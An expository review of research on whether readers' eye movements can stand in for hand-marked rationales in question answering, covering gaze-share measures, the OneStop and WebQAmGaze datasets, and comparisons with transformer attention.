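# Eye Movements as Human Rationales in Question Answering

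## What is a human rationale, and what does an eye tracker record?

A human rationale is the part of a text that a person gives as the reason for an answer, or that researchers think the person used. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems for handling human language, usually collect rationales by asking people to highlight them. An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate, many times a second, where on a screen a person is looking. A few research groups have tested whether recordings of people's eye movements during reading could replace highlighting. Most of their work is on question answering, where a person or a model reads a short text and answers a question about it.

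### A question, a passage and a marked answer

Take an invented passage:

> The lighthouse at Skerry Point burned down in 1911. Two years later the town built a new one of granite. Ada Morley kept its lamp until 1946.

The question is "Who kept the lamp in the new lighthouse?" and the words in bold answer it. In extractive question answering, the answer must be a stretch of the given text, copied word for word. Here, "Ada Morley" is the answer span, the words that annotators would mark as the answer.

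Strictly speaking, the answer span seems too small to be the rationale. To know that Ada Morley is the right answer, a reader also needs "kept its lamp", and has to work out that "its" refers to the new lighthouse and not the burned one. But question-answering datasets come with their answer spans already marked, and researchers often use the span as the rationale. Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023) do this explicitly in *WebQAmGaze*, a collection of webcam eye recordings. They write that the rationale for a question-answering model is the target span in the text that matters for answering correctly.

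The other main dataset, described in *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), has multiple-choice questions. For each question, annotators marked a critical span, the part of the text with the information needed to answer it. Critical spans average 32 words and typically do not contain the answer word for word. A "rationale" can therefore be two words in one study and a sentence or two in another, which matters when comparing their results.

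One of the two main uses of rationales is as extra training data. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that people who label training examples should also highlight the evidence for each label, so that a system could learn from fewer examples.

The other use of human rationales is to evaluate explanations of a model's output. For a given model and input, an explanation method gives each word an importance score, a number for how much that word contributed to the output. Researchers then check whether the words with high scores are the ones that people marked.

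### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Comparing a model's highlights with human ones is a common way to measure plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. A good match therefore doesn't establish that the model's highlights are faithful.

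Suppose a model answers "Ada Morley" only because the question starts with "Who" and the passage names one person. It would give the same answer if the last sentence read "Ada Morley hated the sea." An explanation that highlights "Ada Morley kept its lamp" would look excellent to a human judge, but it would be wrong about why the model gave that answer. If the model instead answers "the town", a faithful explanation might highlight "the town built a new one", far from anything a person would mark. That explanation would match the human rationale poorly, even though a developer needs it to find the fault.

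This is roughly why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgment kept out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Human-marked answers also reflect what people think the model should do, while an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

Highlights that help users aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights wouldn't show how the model works.

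Faithfulness tests intervene on the model instead. In an erasure test, researchers delete the words with the highest importance scores and see whether the output changes. If they delete "kept its lamp" and the model still answers "Ada Morley", a high score on those words looks doubtful. Even these tests are proxies that rest on assumptions. Erasure tests, for instance, assume that each word contributes independently of the rest.

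The problem persists in today's language models, which can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from last month, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

Recordings of human gaze, like highlighted spans, are data about people, so researchers can use them to test whether an explanation is plausible to people, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

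### What the eyes do during reading

When people read, their eyes rest on one place for a moment (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Readers take in text during fixations and very little during saccades, as Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of datasets that record eye movements during reading.

OneStop gives typical values from native English speakers reading newspaper articles for general understanding. An average fixation lasted 192 milliseconds, and an average saccade covered about 15 characters. Readers skipped 36% of the words, meaning they never fixated them, but readers can still take in part of a skipped word while fixating the one beside it. Regressions, which are jumps back to earlier text, made up 23% of saccades.

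Researchers can turn an eye-tracking record into a number for each word in several ways. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) describe the usual ones in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, a guide for newcomers. First-pass time, which many papers call gaze duration, is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it. Total fixation duration is the total length of all fixations on the word, including later visits.

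Say a reader of the lighthouse passage looks at "Morley" for 220 milliseconds, moves on to "lamp", then returns to "Morley" for another 200. The first-pass time for "Morley" is 220 milliseconds and the total fixation duration is 420. Work on question answering mostly uses the total, which makes sense because, unlike first-pass time, it includes the time a reader spends going back to check an answer.

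Conventions differ on skipped words. *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated texts, gives a skipped word a first-pass time of zero. Berzak and colleagues leave unfixated words out of their averages, so their typical total fixation duration of 307 milliseconds covers only words that readers looked at.

An eye tracker records a list of screen positions with times attached. Software groups neighboring samples into fixations, either because they lie close together or because the eye was moving slowly, and then assigns each fixation to the word whose box on the screen contains it. The word measures are calculated from these fixations, so they depend on the software's settings. Jakobi and colleagues point out that a minimum fixation length of 50 milliseconds gives different values from a minimum of 150.

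Readers also look longer at some words than at others, whatever they are looking for. In OneStop, reading times rose with a word's length, its rarity and how hard it was to predict from the words before it. Each additional letter was associated with about 13 milliseconds more total fixation duration. In a classic experiment that Hooge and colleagues describe, readers looked longer at "steward" than at "student" in otherwise identical sentences because "steward" is rarer. Similarly, a reader with no interest in who kept the lamp would probably still look at "Morley" for a long time.

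Equipment also makes a large difference. OneStop used a laboratory tracker that took 1,000 samples a second. The experimenters aimed to recalibrate until the average error fell below 0.3 degrees of visual angle, and they achieved an average of 0.24 degrees, or about 0.7 letter widths. WebQAmGaze used webcams that took about 25 samples a second. Its software's developers had reported an average error of 4.17 degrees, which would be about twelve letter widths on OneStop's screen.

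### Gaze share

Some people read twice as fast as others, so raw times are awkward to compare or average. The usual fix is to divide. A word's gaze share for one reader is the total fixation duration on that word divided by the reader's total for the whole passage. (Papers call this "relative fixation duration" or "speed-normalized" duration.) Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, then average over readers:

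$$\text{mean gaze share}(w) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{TF_s(w)}{\sum_{w'}TF_s(w')}$$

Here *TF*ₛ(*w*) is the total fixation duration of reader *s* on word *w*, the sum in the denominator runs over every word in the passage, and *S* is the number of readers.

For a worked case, treat "Ada Morley kept its lamp until 1946" as the whole passage and give it to two readers, with invented times in milliseconds:

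| Word | Reader 1, time | Reader 1, share | Reader 2, time | Reader 2, share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 280 | 0.20 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Morley | 420 | 0.30 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| kept | 210 | 0.15 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| its | 0 | 0.00 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| lamp | 280 | 0.20 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| until | 0 | 0.00 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1946 | 210 | 0.15 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
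| Total | 1,400 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Reader 1 spent 700 milliseconds on the answer, "Ada Morley", which was 50% of that reader's time on the passage. Reader 2 spent 800 milliseconds on it but read the whole passage more slowly, so the share was only 40%. The mean share is 45%. If both readers had spread their time evenly over the seven words, the two answer words would have received about 29%.

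A word's share of the reading time can fall just because another word got a longer look, since the shares always add up to one. Shares also shrink as passages grow. The English texts in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) average 97 words, and the answers average 2.6. If readers looked at every word equally, the answer would get less than 3% of the reading time. Even a modest tendency to look longer at the answer could double that share, and more than 90% of the reading time would still go to other words.

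### The proposal

Marking rationales by hand takes time and money, and the results depend on the instructions and the annotators. Ribeiro and colleagues add that marking is a conscious act, so it involves subjective judgment. They hypothesize that researchers can extract rationales from eye movements "without the need for annotators to manually mark which spans are relevant". Brandl and colleagues similarly write that people can "naturally solve the task while reading the text", without having to mark anything afterward.

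The proposal depends on information-seeking reading, in which people see the question before the text and can look for the answer. In ordinary reading, they read for general understanding and see the question only afterward. A reader who does not yet know that the question is about the lamp has no reason to linger on Ada Morley.

Recording gaze saves money over collecting rationales by hand only if the equipment is cheap. Brandl and colleagues say that laboratory recording costs at least as much as manual collection, so they turned to webcams. They write that webcam gaze cannot yet fully replace high-quality marked rationales, but they think it provides useful information where collecting those is not feasible.

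Malmaud and colleagues consider gaze as a training signal, calling it "a soft form of text annotation". A marked span only separates the words inside it from those outside, while gaze gives every word in the passage a graded value, including those inside the span. In principle, a model could learn something from these values that it could not learn from the span.

The proposal makes three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. The most modest is that readers look longer at words inside the span marked as the answer than at words outside it. Anyone with eye recordings and a marked text can check this.

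Saying that gaze shows what the reader *used* is a bigger step. A reader may dwell on "Morley" because the name is unfamiliar, and may only glance at "kept" but rely on it completely. Hooge and colleagues caution that people can look longer at something because it takes more mental work, because they like it, or for no specific reason, and that people don't always attend to what they are looking at. Marked spans cannot settle what the reader used, because people may not mark everything they relied on.

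The practical claim that gaze is useful for judging or training models is separate from the claim that gaze shows what readers used to answer. Training on gaze could improve a model's accuracy even if gaze were a poor guide to what readers used, since the improvement doesn't depend on anyone knowing why readers looked where they did. Even a perfect record of what readers used might not be useful if, for instance, the model already finds the answer without help.

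## Do readers spend longer on the text that holds the answer?

On average, readers spend longer on the text that holds the answer if they know the question before they start. Researchers have found this with news articles and exam passages, in native speakers and second-language readers. But in the largest of these datasets, people who knew the question read the rest of the text faster and spent no more time on the relevant part than people who didn't know the question.

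Studies usually give the same texts to two groups, one reading to find specific information and the other reading ordinarily. If the information seekers spend relatively more time on the relevant words, the question is probably responsible, since both groups read the same words. Comparing answers with other words in the text would not be enough, because answers are often names or long, rare words, which tend to take longer to read anyway.

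*Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading* (Shubi and Berzak, 2023) summarizes two earlier, related experiments. In 1979, Rothkopf and Billington gave people learning goals, worded as comprehension questions, before they read a text. These readers made more and longer fixations on text relevant to the goals, and they finished sooner than people who were reading normally. In 2002, Kaakinen, Hyönä and Keenan asked people to read a text from a particular perspective and found that they looked longer at information relevant to that perspective.

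### When the answer is a name

*Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention* (Hahn and Keller, 2017) narrowed the reader's goal to answering a single question. Twenty participants read 20 newspaper texts and answered one multiple-choice question about each, and ten of the participants saw the question before the text. The answers were names that appeared in the text. For example, readers of an article about a hummus recall had to say in which state a store's sample had tested positive for Listeria (Michigan).

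| | Question shown after the text | Question shown before the text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words fixated | 50% | 34% |
| First-pass time per word | 261 ms | 211 ms |
| Total fixation duration per word | 338 ms | 263 ms |
| Questions answered correctly | 70% | 89% |

People who knew the question skipped more words, read faster and still answered better.

Hahn and Keller fitted a statistical model to see which words readers spent longer on, accounting for each word's predictability and position in the text, whether it was a name, and whether it occurred in the question. Total fixation duration was about 53 milliseconds longer for names than for other words, which is why the comparison between groups is needed. Knowing the question increased the time on answer words, relative to other words, by about 70 milliseconds. The corresponding increase in first-pass time was only about 13 milliseconds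 and was not statistically significant, so most of the extra time seems to have come from readers going back to the answer.

With ten people in each group, these numbers are rough. They do fit a theory of reading that Hahn and Keller were testing, which is that people trade off success at a task against the effort of looking at words. They built the theory into a neural network called NEAT. One part of it goes through a text and decides for each word whether to fixate or skip it, and another part tries to answer the question from the fixated words alone. Training minimizes the average of

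$$-\log P(a \mid \omega, t, q) \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \omega \rVert_1}{N}$$

Here *t* is the text, *q* the question and *a* the correct answer. The list *ω* has a 1 for each fixated word and a 0 for each skipped one, and *N* is the number of words. The first term is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The second is the share of words fixated, multiplied by a weight *α*. Each fixation increases the second term, so the network should learn to make only those that help it answer.

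To imitate the two groups of readers, Hahn and Keller trained one version of their model in which the question influences which words the model reads and another in which it doesn't. Neither version learned from eye-tracking data. *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Network-based Attention* (2018), the longer paper on the same model, reports that it accounts for how people read in both conditions. On this theory, a reader with a question benefits mainly by spending less effort on text that doesn't help.

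### When the reader has to work the answer out

Looking for a name is an unusually easy search. To test whether the effect holds for questions in general, Malmaud and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 269 native English speakers reading the OneStop articles, which come from the *Guardian*. The articles have 162 paragraphs, with three questions for each. Each participant read 54 paragraphs and answered one question about each.

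In the information-seeking group, people read the question without the answer options, then the paragraph, then the question again, and finally the question with four options. They could not return to the paragraph. The ordinary readers followed the same steps except the first, so they had to be ready for any question.

Each paragraph has three questions. Two of them have the same or largely overlapping critical spans, and the third has a different one, so a sentence that matters for one reader is irrelevant for another reader of the same paragraph. This makes it harder to attribute the result to some peculiarity of the sentences that annotators tend to mark.

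Malmaud and colleagues analyzed the trials in which people answered correctly. Information-seeking readers spent significantly longer per word inside the critical span than outside it. Ordinary readers spent slightly less time per word inside it, so the critical spans don't seem to cause longer reading by themselves. Information-seeking readers also spent less time on the whole passage, and they answered 86.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for ordinary readers.

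### Reading the rest less

Readers could spend longer inside the critical span than outside it because they slow down for the relevant text or because they speed up for the rest. To separate these possibilities, Shubi and Berzak divided each paragraph into the text before the span, the span itself and the text after it. They used the recordings of the same 269 people but kept the trials with wrong answers, for a total of 14,524 trials.

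Information seekers spent 60 milliseconds less than ordinary readers on each word before the span and 48 milliseconds less on each word after it. Shubi and Berzak found no significant difference inside the span (*p* = 0.361).

They also report how the three regions differ within each group, so all six averages fit on one scale. The table sets ordinary readers' time before the span to zero and gives the other averages relative to it, in milliseconds per word.

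| | Before the span | Inside the span | After the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0 | −19 | −33 |
| Information-seeking reading | −60 | −25 | about −80 |

Ordinary readers get faster as they go through a paragraph. Information seekers read quickly, then more slowly, then quickly again. Their slower stretch is slow only compared with the rest of their own reading. In that stretch they are about 6 milliseconds per word faster than ordinary readers (−25 versus −19), but this difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

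When gaze is used as a rationale, a span's share of reading time doesn't show whether readers spent longer on the span or less time on the rest of the text. Suppose an ordinary reader spends 200 milliseconds on every word of a 109-word paragraph, the average length in OneStop. A critical span of 32 words gets 6.4 of the 21.8 seconds, or 29%. Now suppose an information seeker also spends 200 milliseconds on each word of the span, but only 145 on each of the other 77 words. The span still gets 6.4 seconds, but the whole paragraph takes about 17.6, so the span's share rises by about a quarter, to 36%.

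A passage gets a high share of gaze time partly because the reader skimmed the rest of the text. Annotators, by contrast, can mark the same sentence whether they skimmed the rest or studied it. Gaze will therefore work badly as a rationale for people who read everything with equal care, because their reading times would be nearly equal across the text even if they knew exactly which sentence answered the question.

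### Seeking, solving and wrapping up

Shubi and Berzak describe the information seekers' behavior as a strategy with three stages, which they call seek, solve and wrap-up.

People looking for an answer skim until they reach the critical span, the text that contains it. Their time per word drops quickly at the start of the paragraph and then stays short and roughly constant, whereas ordinary readers keep getting faster. At the span, the people looking for an answer slow to about an ordinary pace and work it out. In the wrap-up stage they speed up again, and their time per word falls more steeply than that of ordinary readers as they move away from the span.

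These stages are averages over many readers and paragraphs. An individual might find the answer late, miss it the first time or read the whole paragraph twice. Some of the fall at the end may also come from people who stopped reading early, since participants could press a button to move on at any time.

Other evidence suggests that people read the surrounding text less thoroughly. Shubi and Berzak measured how strongly a word's length, rarity and predictability affected total fixation duration in each region. These effects were weaker for information seekers than for ordinary readers before and after the span, but about equally strong in both groups inside it.

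Long and rare words in the relevant sentence slow readers as much as usual, which makes it harder to use gaze to pick out single words. The experiments support using gaze to find the relevant stretch of text much more strongly than using it to rank the words within that stretch.

### Why rereading matters

Reading times differ between regions only when the measure includes later visits to a word. In first-pass time, information seekers were moderately faster than ordinary readers in all three regions, including the critical span, and neither group read the regions differently. Shubi and Berzak conclude that rereading, especially of words in the critical span, is crucial when people read with a question in mind.

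The lighthouse passage suggests one reason for this. A reader who wants to know who kept the lamp reaches "Ada Morley" before "kept its lamp", so they can't know that the name is the answer until they read the next few words. They may then go back to check.

Regressions fit this account. Before the span, information seekers made fewer regressions than ordinary readers, 0.29 per fixated word against 0.34. They made more regressions within the span, 0.35 against 0.31. From the text after the span, they were also more likely than ordinary readers to regress to it, though such long jumps were rare in both groups (about 0.05 and 0.04 per word).

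This is consistent with the finding that both groups spent about the same total time inside the span. Information seekers read it somewhat faster the first time, but they did not cut back on rereading it as they did elsewhere. Researchers who measured only first-pass times could therefore easily conclude that the question doesn't affect where people look.

### Comparing gaze with marked words

OneStop's critical spans are too long to show which of their words matter. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, compared reading times with something closer to a word-by-word highlighted rationale.

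The experiment used 800 questions from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students, each with its own passage of 117 to 456 words. Twenty-five Chinese university students with good English read each passage after seeing its question, and had up to two minutes per passage. A correct answer earned a bonus that shrank as they took longer, while a wrong one earned nothing. They read at 457 words a minute on average, almost twice the normal speed of native readers, and answered 78% of the questions correctly.

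Answering these questions takes more than matching words. A simple program that chose the option whose words looked most like words in the passage got 25.6% right, barely better than guessing among four options. A program that compared word meanings got 27.3%.

In a separate group, at least 26 annotators per question each chose up to five key words. Zou and colleagues then showed each set of words to another person, who had to answer the question from those words alone, and discarded the set if that person failed. A word's relevance was the share of the remaining sets that included it, so a word in 15 of 20 remaining sets would score 0.75.

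This is an unusually demanding way of collecting rationales, because most annotators' highlights are never tested to see whether someone could answer from them. Here, about 76% of the attempts succeeded for questions about details and 68% for questions about the whole passage.

The relevance scores predicted how long people looked at words even after Zou and colleagues controlled for each word's position on the screen, length, frequency and predictability. Readers also spent more time on the line with the highest relevance. As in OneStop, relevance mainly affected rereading. It influenced how often people returned to a word much more than how long they looked at it the first time.

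Where readers spent their time also depended on the kind of question. Zou and colleagues called a question local if it asked about a fact, a cause or an inference from a detail, and global if it asked for the theme, the best title or the author's purpose. Words relevant to local questions were spread fairly evenly through the passages, while those relevant to global questions tended to come near the beginning. Readers answering global questions also spent more time near the beginning, so position on the screen predicted reading time better for global questions than for local ones.

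Global questions, such as choosing a title for an article, don't fit the idea of an answer span well because the reader can't point to a couple of words that contain the answer. Readers might also look longer at the opening lines either because those lines are relevant or because they habitually read openings carefully. Most of the work on replacing marked answers with gaze uses local questions.

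### Do models look where people look?

Zou and colleagues also asked whether neural networks that answer the same questions give weight to the same words. They used BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three language models from around 2019. All are transformers, networks that combine information from different words by taking averages weighted by numbers called attention weights.

Each model had 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, so every word received 144 numbers. Zou and colleagues used linear regression to find the combination of these numbers that best predicted people's total fixation duration, then tested it on data left out of the fitting. They report the correlation between predicted and actual times, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation.

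| What predicts reading time | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of each word to words in the question | about 0.2 |
| Attention in an older, recurrent network | about 0.1 |
| Attention in transformers with random parameters | about 0.3 |
| Attention in transformers trained on general text | about 0.5 |

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in reading times, and one of 0.5 for about 25%. So readers did much more than look for words from the question, and transformer attention accounted for a good part of this. Additional training on the exam questions improved the prediction for local questions but not for global ones.

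Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that people distribute their attention so as to do well at the task. The idea is reasonable, but the attention weights are weaker evidence for it than the figure of 0.5 suggests. The figure comes from models trained to predict words in ordinary text but not yet trained to answer exam questions. Even untrained models with random parameters reached 0.3. Part of the reason may be that people look longer at long words, and the method also tends to give long words more attention. Transformers split long words into several pieces, and the researchers added up the attention on the pieces, so long words would get more even if the model spread its attention evenly.

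One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that the researchers wanted to compare people with an optimal way of distributing attention, but the models produced 144 distributions, and a regression combined them by fitting human data. In their reply, Zou and colleagues used a plain average of all 144 instead. The correlation was 0.3, still well above the recurrent network's.

Attention did contain some information that the simpler measures lacked. Its correlation with reading time was still about 0.3 after removing the effects of layout and word properties, and about 0.2 after also removing the effect of the annotators' relevance scores. Another reviewer suspected that limiting each annotator to five words had made the relevance scores too crude. Zou and colleagues replied that pooling the annotators' choices gave some relevance to an average of 21 words per passage for local questions and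 26 for global ones.

Attention in the models' early layers depended on basic properties of words, regardless of training. In the late layers, it tracked the annotators' relevance scores, but only in models trained on the exam questions. This roughly parallels human reading, in which the first look at a word depends mostly on the word itself and later looks depend more on the question.

### Faster readers and readers without a question

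The 800-question experiment alone could not show that the question caused people to look longer at relevant words. Relevant words were generally longer content words, which take more time to read anyway, and statistical correction for length and frequency may not fully remove this difference. Zou and colleagues therefore ran three smaller experiments on 96 of the questions, with 20 people in each.

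| Readers | Question known beforehand? | Words per minute | Effect of relevance on reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language, one type of question at a time | Yes | 457 | Largest |
| Second-language, question types mixed | Yes | 298 | Smaller |
| Native English speakers, types mixed | Yes | 506 | Smaller still |
| Second-language, types mixed | No | 225 | Not significant as a predictor |

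When people read without a question, layout and word properties still predicted their reading times, but the relevance scores did not. This is the study's strongest evidence that the question caused the link between relevance and reading time, and it doesn't depend on any neural network.

The drop between the first two rows suggests that people learn strategies for particular kinds of question. Someone who has just answered dozens of questions about titles knows where to look for the next answer. Participants in the mixed experiment couldn't prepare this way, and they read more slowly and less selectively.

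The weaker effect in native speakers is more worrying for using gaze as a rationale. They answered about as many questions correctly as the second-language readers, so they presumably found the relevant information, but they didn't linger on it as much. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers may take in relevant words so efficiently that they need no extra time, or may attend to them without moving their eyes.

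This could also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people with a goal spend more time on relevant sentences. Kaakinen and colleagues proposed in 2003 that the effect is weaker for readers who have a larger working memory or know the topic. If so, the eye movements of the people best able to answer a question may reveal the least about how they did it.

OneStop's readers were also native speakers, but their reading times showed a clear contrast. These results don't necessarily conflict. OneStop compares a span of about 32 words with the rest of the paragraph, while Zou and colleagues tried to predict the time on each word from a few key words. Zou's native speakers were also reading fast to earn a bonus. At 506 words a minute, they were skimming nearly everything, so they had less room to speed up on the irrelevant parts.

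### The full OneStop dataset and single readers

Berzak and colleagues published the full OneStop dataset in December 2025, with 360 native speakers instead of the 269 in the earlier analyses. Half did information-seeking reading and half did ordinary reading. The recordings total 152 hours and cover 2.6 million words, more than all earlier public datasets of this kind for native English readers combined. Each of the 486 questions has recordings from 20 people who knew the question and 20 who didn't.

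Participants also saw each paragraph either in the newspaper's original wording or in a simplified version. At the end of the session, they reread two of their ten articles with different questions, so researchers can compare how the same person reads the same paragraph with different goals.

The readers in OneStop are all native speakers. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) describes a companion dataset, OneStopL2, with 278 second-language readers from ten language backgrounds. The paper is about measuring language proficiency and concentrates on the 154 readers who did not know the question in advance; the other 124 did. The recordings should make it possible to check whether second-language readers spend longer on relevant text in the OneStop articles.

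All the effects described so far are averages over many readers or many paragraphs. Someone who wants to replace annotators with an eye tracker would want to use only a few readers per text, ideally one. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, tested how well a program could use one person's eye movements over one paragraph to identify which of the paragraph's three questions that person had in mind.

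Hadar and colleagues began with two simple methods based on gaze share. Both represent words and questions as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. One averages the embeddings of the paragraph's words, weighted by gaze share, and picks the question closest to that average. The other picks the question whose similarity to each word best matches the gaze shares. These methods chose correctly 33.4% and 34.2% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers suspect that one person's reading times on one paragraph are too noisy for such methods.

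A neural network trained on other recordings did considerably better, at 49.3%. When it only had to separate questions with different critical spans, it was right 70.9% of the time, against about 55% by chance. For two questions about the *same* span, it was right 57.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. Readers with different questions about the same span therefore read differently, but a single reading is only weak evidence of which question the reader had.

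The network relied much more on the order in which people fixated words than on other features of each fixation, such as its duration. Gaze share doesn't capture that order. A reader who jumps back from "lamp" to "Morley" can have the same gaze shares as one who looks at "Morley" for longer, though the jump is a better clue to what the reader was looking for.

Hadar and colleagues also found that the network gave the correct question a higher probability when people had spent longer on the words inside that question's critical span, and a lower one when they had spent longer on the words before or after it. Shubi and Berzak found the same contrast in the averages, and it varies a good deal from one reading to the next.

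## How well can the marked answer be recovered from gaze?

Webcam recordings of gaze are only a weak guide to the marked answer. Brandl and colleagues found that a word in the answer got more gaze than a word elsewhere in the text about 60% of the time in English and Spanish and about 70% of the time in German, compared with 50% by chance. Readers could produce scores like these without lingering on the answer, just by stopping once they reach it.

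### The WebQAmGaze recordings

The recordings come from WebQAmGaze, which Ribeiro and colleagues collected from 600 people reading in English, German, Spanish or Turkish. They paid 350 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, recruited 240 unpaid volunteers online, and brought ten more people into a laboratory. Most of the texts come from XQuAD, a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions and marked answers, professionally translated from English into other languages.

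Each person read five texts normally and then five to find information. For each of the last five, they saw a question before reading the text. They pressed the space bar as soon as they found the answer and then typed it in, so they had no reason to read further.

Ribeiro and colleagues kept 353 of the 600 participants. Most of the people they dropped had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and many others had a setup that recorded fewer than ten samples a second.

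The remaining recordings are still imprecise. When people looked at test dots, the estimated gaze was on average roughly 100 pixels from the dot, ranging from 77 to 138 depending on the screen resolution. Words were 40 pixels high, and the lines of an XQuAD text were about 72 pixels apart, based on the published font settings. A typical error could therefore shift the estimated gaze to the line above or below, or sideways past a short word like "in", which was 48 pixels wide.

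Ribeiro and colleagues also report each participant's calibration accuracy, the percentage of gaze samples that landed within 100 pixels of the dot. The average was 32%. Participants who scored below 60% were asked to calibrate again but could continue even if the second attempt was no better.

These errors partly cancel out when researchers average over many readers. A few of the ordinary-reading texts came from MECO, a collection of laboratory recordings, so Ribeiro and colleagues could compare webcam and laboratory gaze shares for the same words. Most correlations were between 0.5 and 0.76. The highest came from a Turkish text with 117 webcam readers, and the lowest, 0.35, came from another Turkish text with only four.

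I would expect some correlation even from very poor recordings, though.

A long word has a wide box on the screen ("competitive" was 150 pixels wide), so more stray looks land on it than on a short one. In the laboratory, people do look longer at long words. Word length alone would therefore make the two sets of recordings agree to some extent.

### Scoring the recovery

Brandl and colleagues used the information-seeking recordings in English, Spanish and German. For each text they averaged the readers' gaze shares and asked how well the result separated the words in the marked answer from the rest. Their measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer word has a higher score than a randomly chosen other word:

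$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\left(\mathbb{1}[g_a>g_b]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[g_a=g_b]\right)$$

Here *A* is the set of answer words, *B* is the set of other words, and *g* is a word's mean gaze share. Each pair counts as 1 if the answer word has the higher share, one half if the shares are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a six-word text has gaze shares of 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, and the third and fifth words are the answer. The third word's share (0.30) is higher than those of all four non-answer words, and the fifth word's (0.12) is higher than two of them (0.10 and 0.08). Of the 8 pairs of one answer word and one non-answer word, the answer word has the higher share in 6, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

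The table shows the results and some differences between the languages that could have affected them. The last row is the share of lost pairs multiplied by the number of other words in an average text.

| | English | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 126 | 51 | 19 |
| Texts | 71 | 42 | 25 |
| Average words per text | 97 | 96 | 80 |
| Average words per answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Average calibration accuracy | 31% | 38% | 39% |
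| Average ROC-AUC | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Other words ranked above a typical answer word | 38 | 37 | 24 |

In an average English text, about 38 other words rank above a typical answer word, so the ranking can't be used to find a two-word answer.

We can estimate from ROC-AUC how often the word with the most gaze belongs to the answer if we assume that the scores of answer words and other words follow bell curves of the same width. With a ROC-AUC of 0.6, the top word in a 97-word text would belong to the answer about 6% of the time, compared with 3% for a word picked at random. With a ROC-AUC of 0.8, it would belong to the answer about a quarter of the time.

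Some methods for explaining language models recover the marked answers much better than gaze does, so the low scores don't mean the answers are impossible to recover. But the test is harsh in that it counts looks at supporting words as mistakes. Someone reading the lighthouse passage might look hard at "kept its lamp" to check that Ada Morley is the right person, but only "Ada Morley" is marked.

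### What raises and lowers the score

The German result is the most encouraging but the least certain, because it comes from only 19 readers and 25 texts. Each person read five texts for information, so each German text had about four readers, compared with nine for each English text. Averaging over fewer readers should have made the German scores worse, but the German answers were shorter and the calibration was better than in English, and either could have helped.

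Within English, the score was about 10 percentage points higher for short answers than for long ones. Brandl and colleagues suggest that finding a short answer in a long text takes more time, so the tracker collects more fixations. A simpler possibility is that long answers contain words like "of" and "the", which people often skip. Readers may also recognize a long answer from its first words and press the key before reading the rest.

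Median scores were slightly higher for longer texts (62.1%) than for shorter ones (57.1%). Scores also fell the later the answer came in the text.

To test whether better recordings would help, Brandl and colleagues used two of the English sets of texts to compare the paid workers with 19 unpaid volunteers and with ten people who used the same laptop in a darkened room. Calibration accuracy averaged 24% for the paid workers and just over 40% for each of the other groups. The volunteers had the best recovery scores, with medians of 77% to 81%.

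This large improvement suggests that the 0.6 for English partly reflects bad recordings, but calibration probably isn't the whole explanation. The group in the darkened room had similar calibration accuracy to the volunteers but scored lower. The volunteers were collaborators of the researchers and may have taken more care, whereas paid workers earned more per hour by finishing quickly. There were also nearly twice as many volunteers as people in the darkened room, so their averages may have been less noisy. Two sets contain only ten information-seeking texts, so a few easy questions could have affected the scores.

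Removing wrong answers and people with calibration accuracy below 20% raised the scores only marginally across the full data. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly found that removing these people didn't generally bring the webcam data closer to the laboratory data. They point out that calibration accuracy doesn't reflect other problems, such as a low sampling rate.

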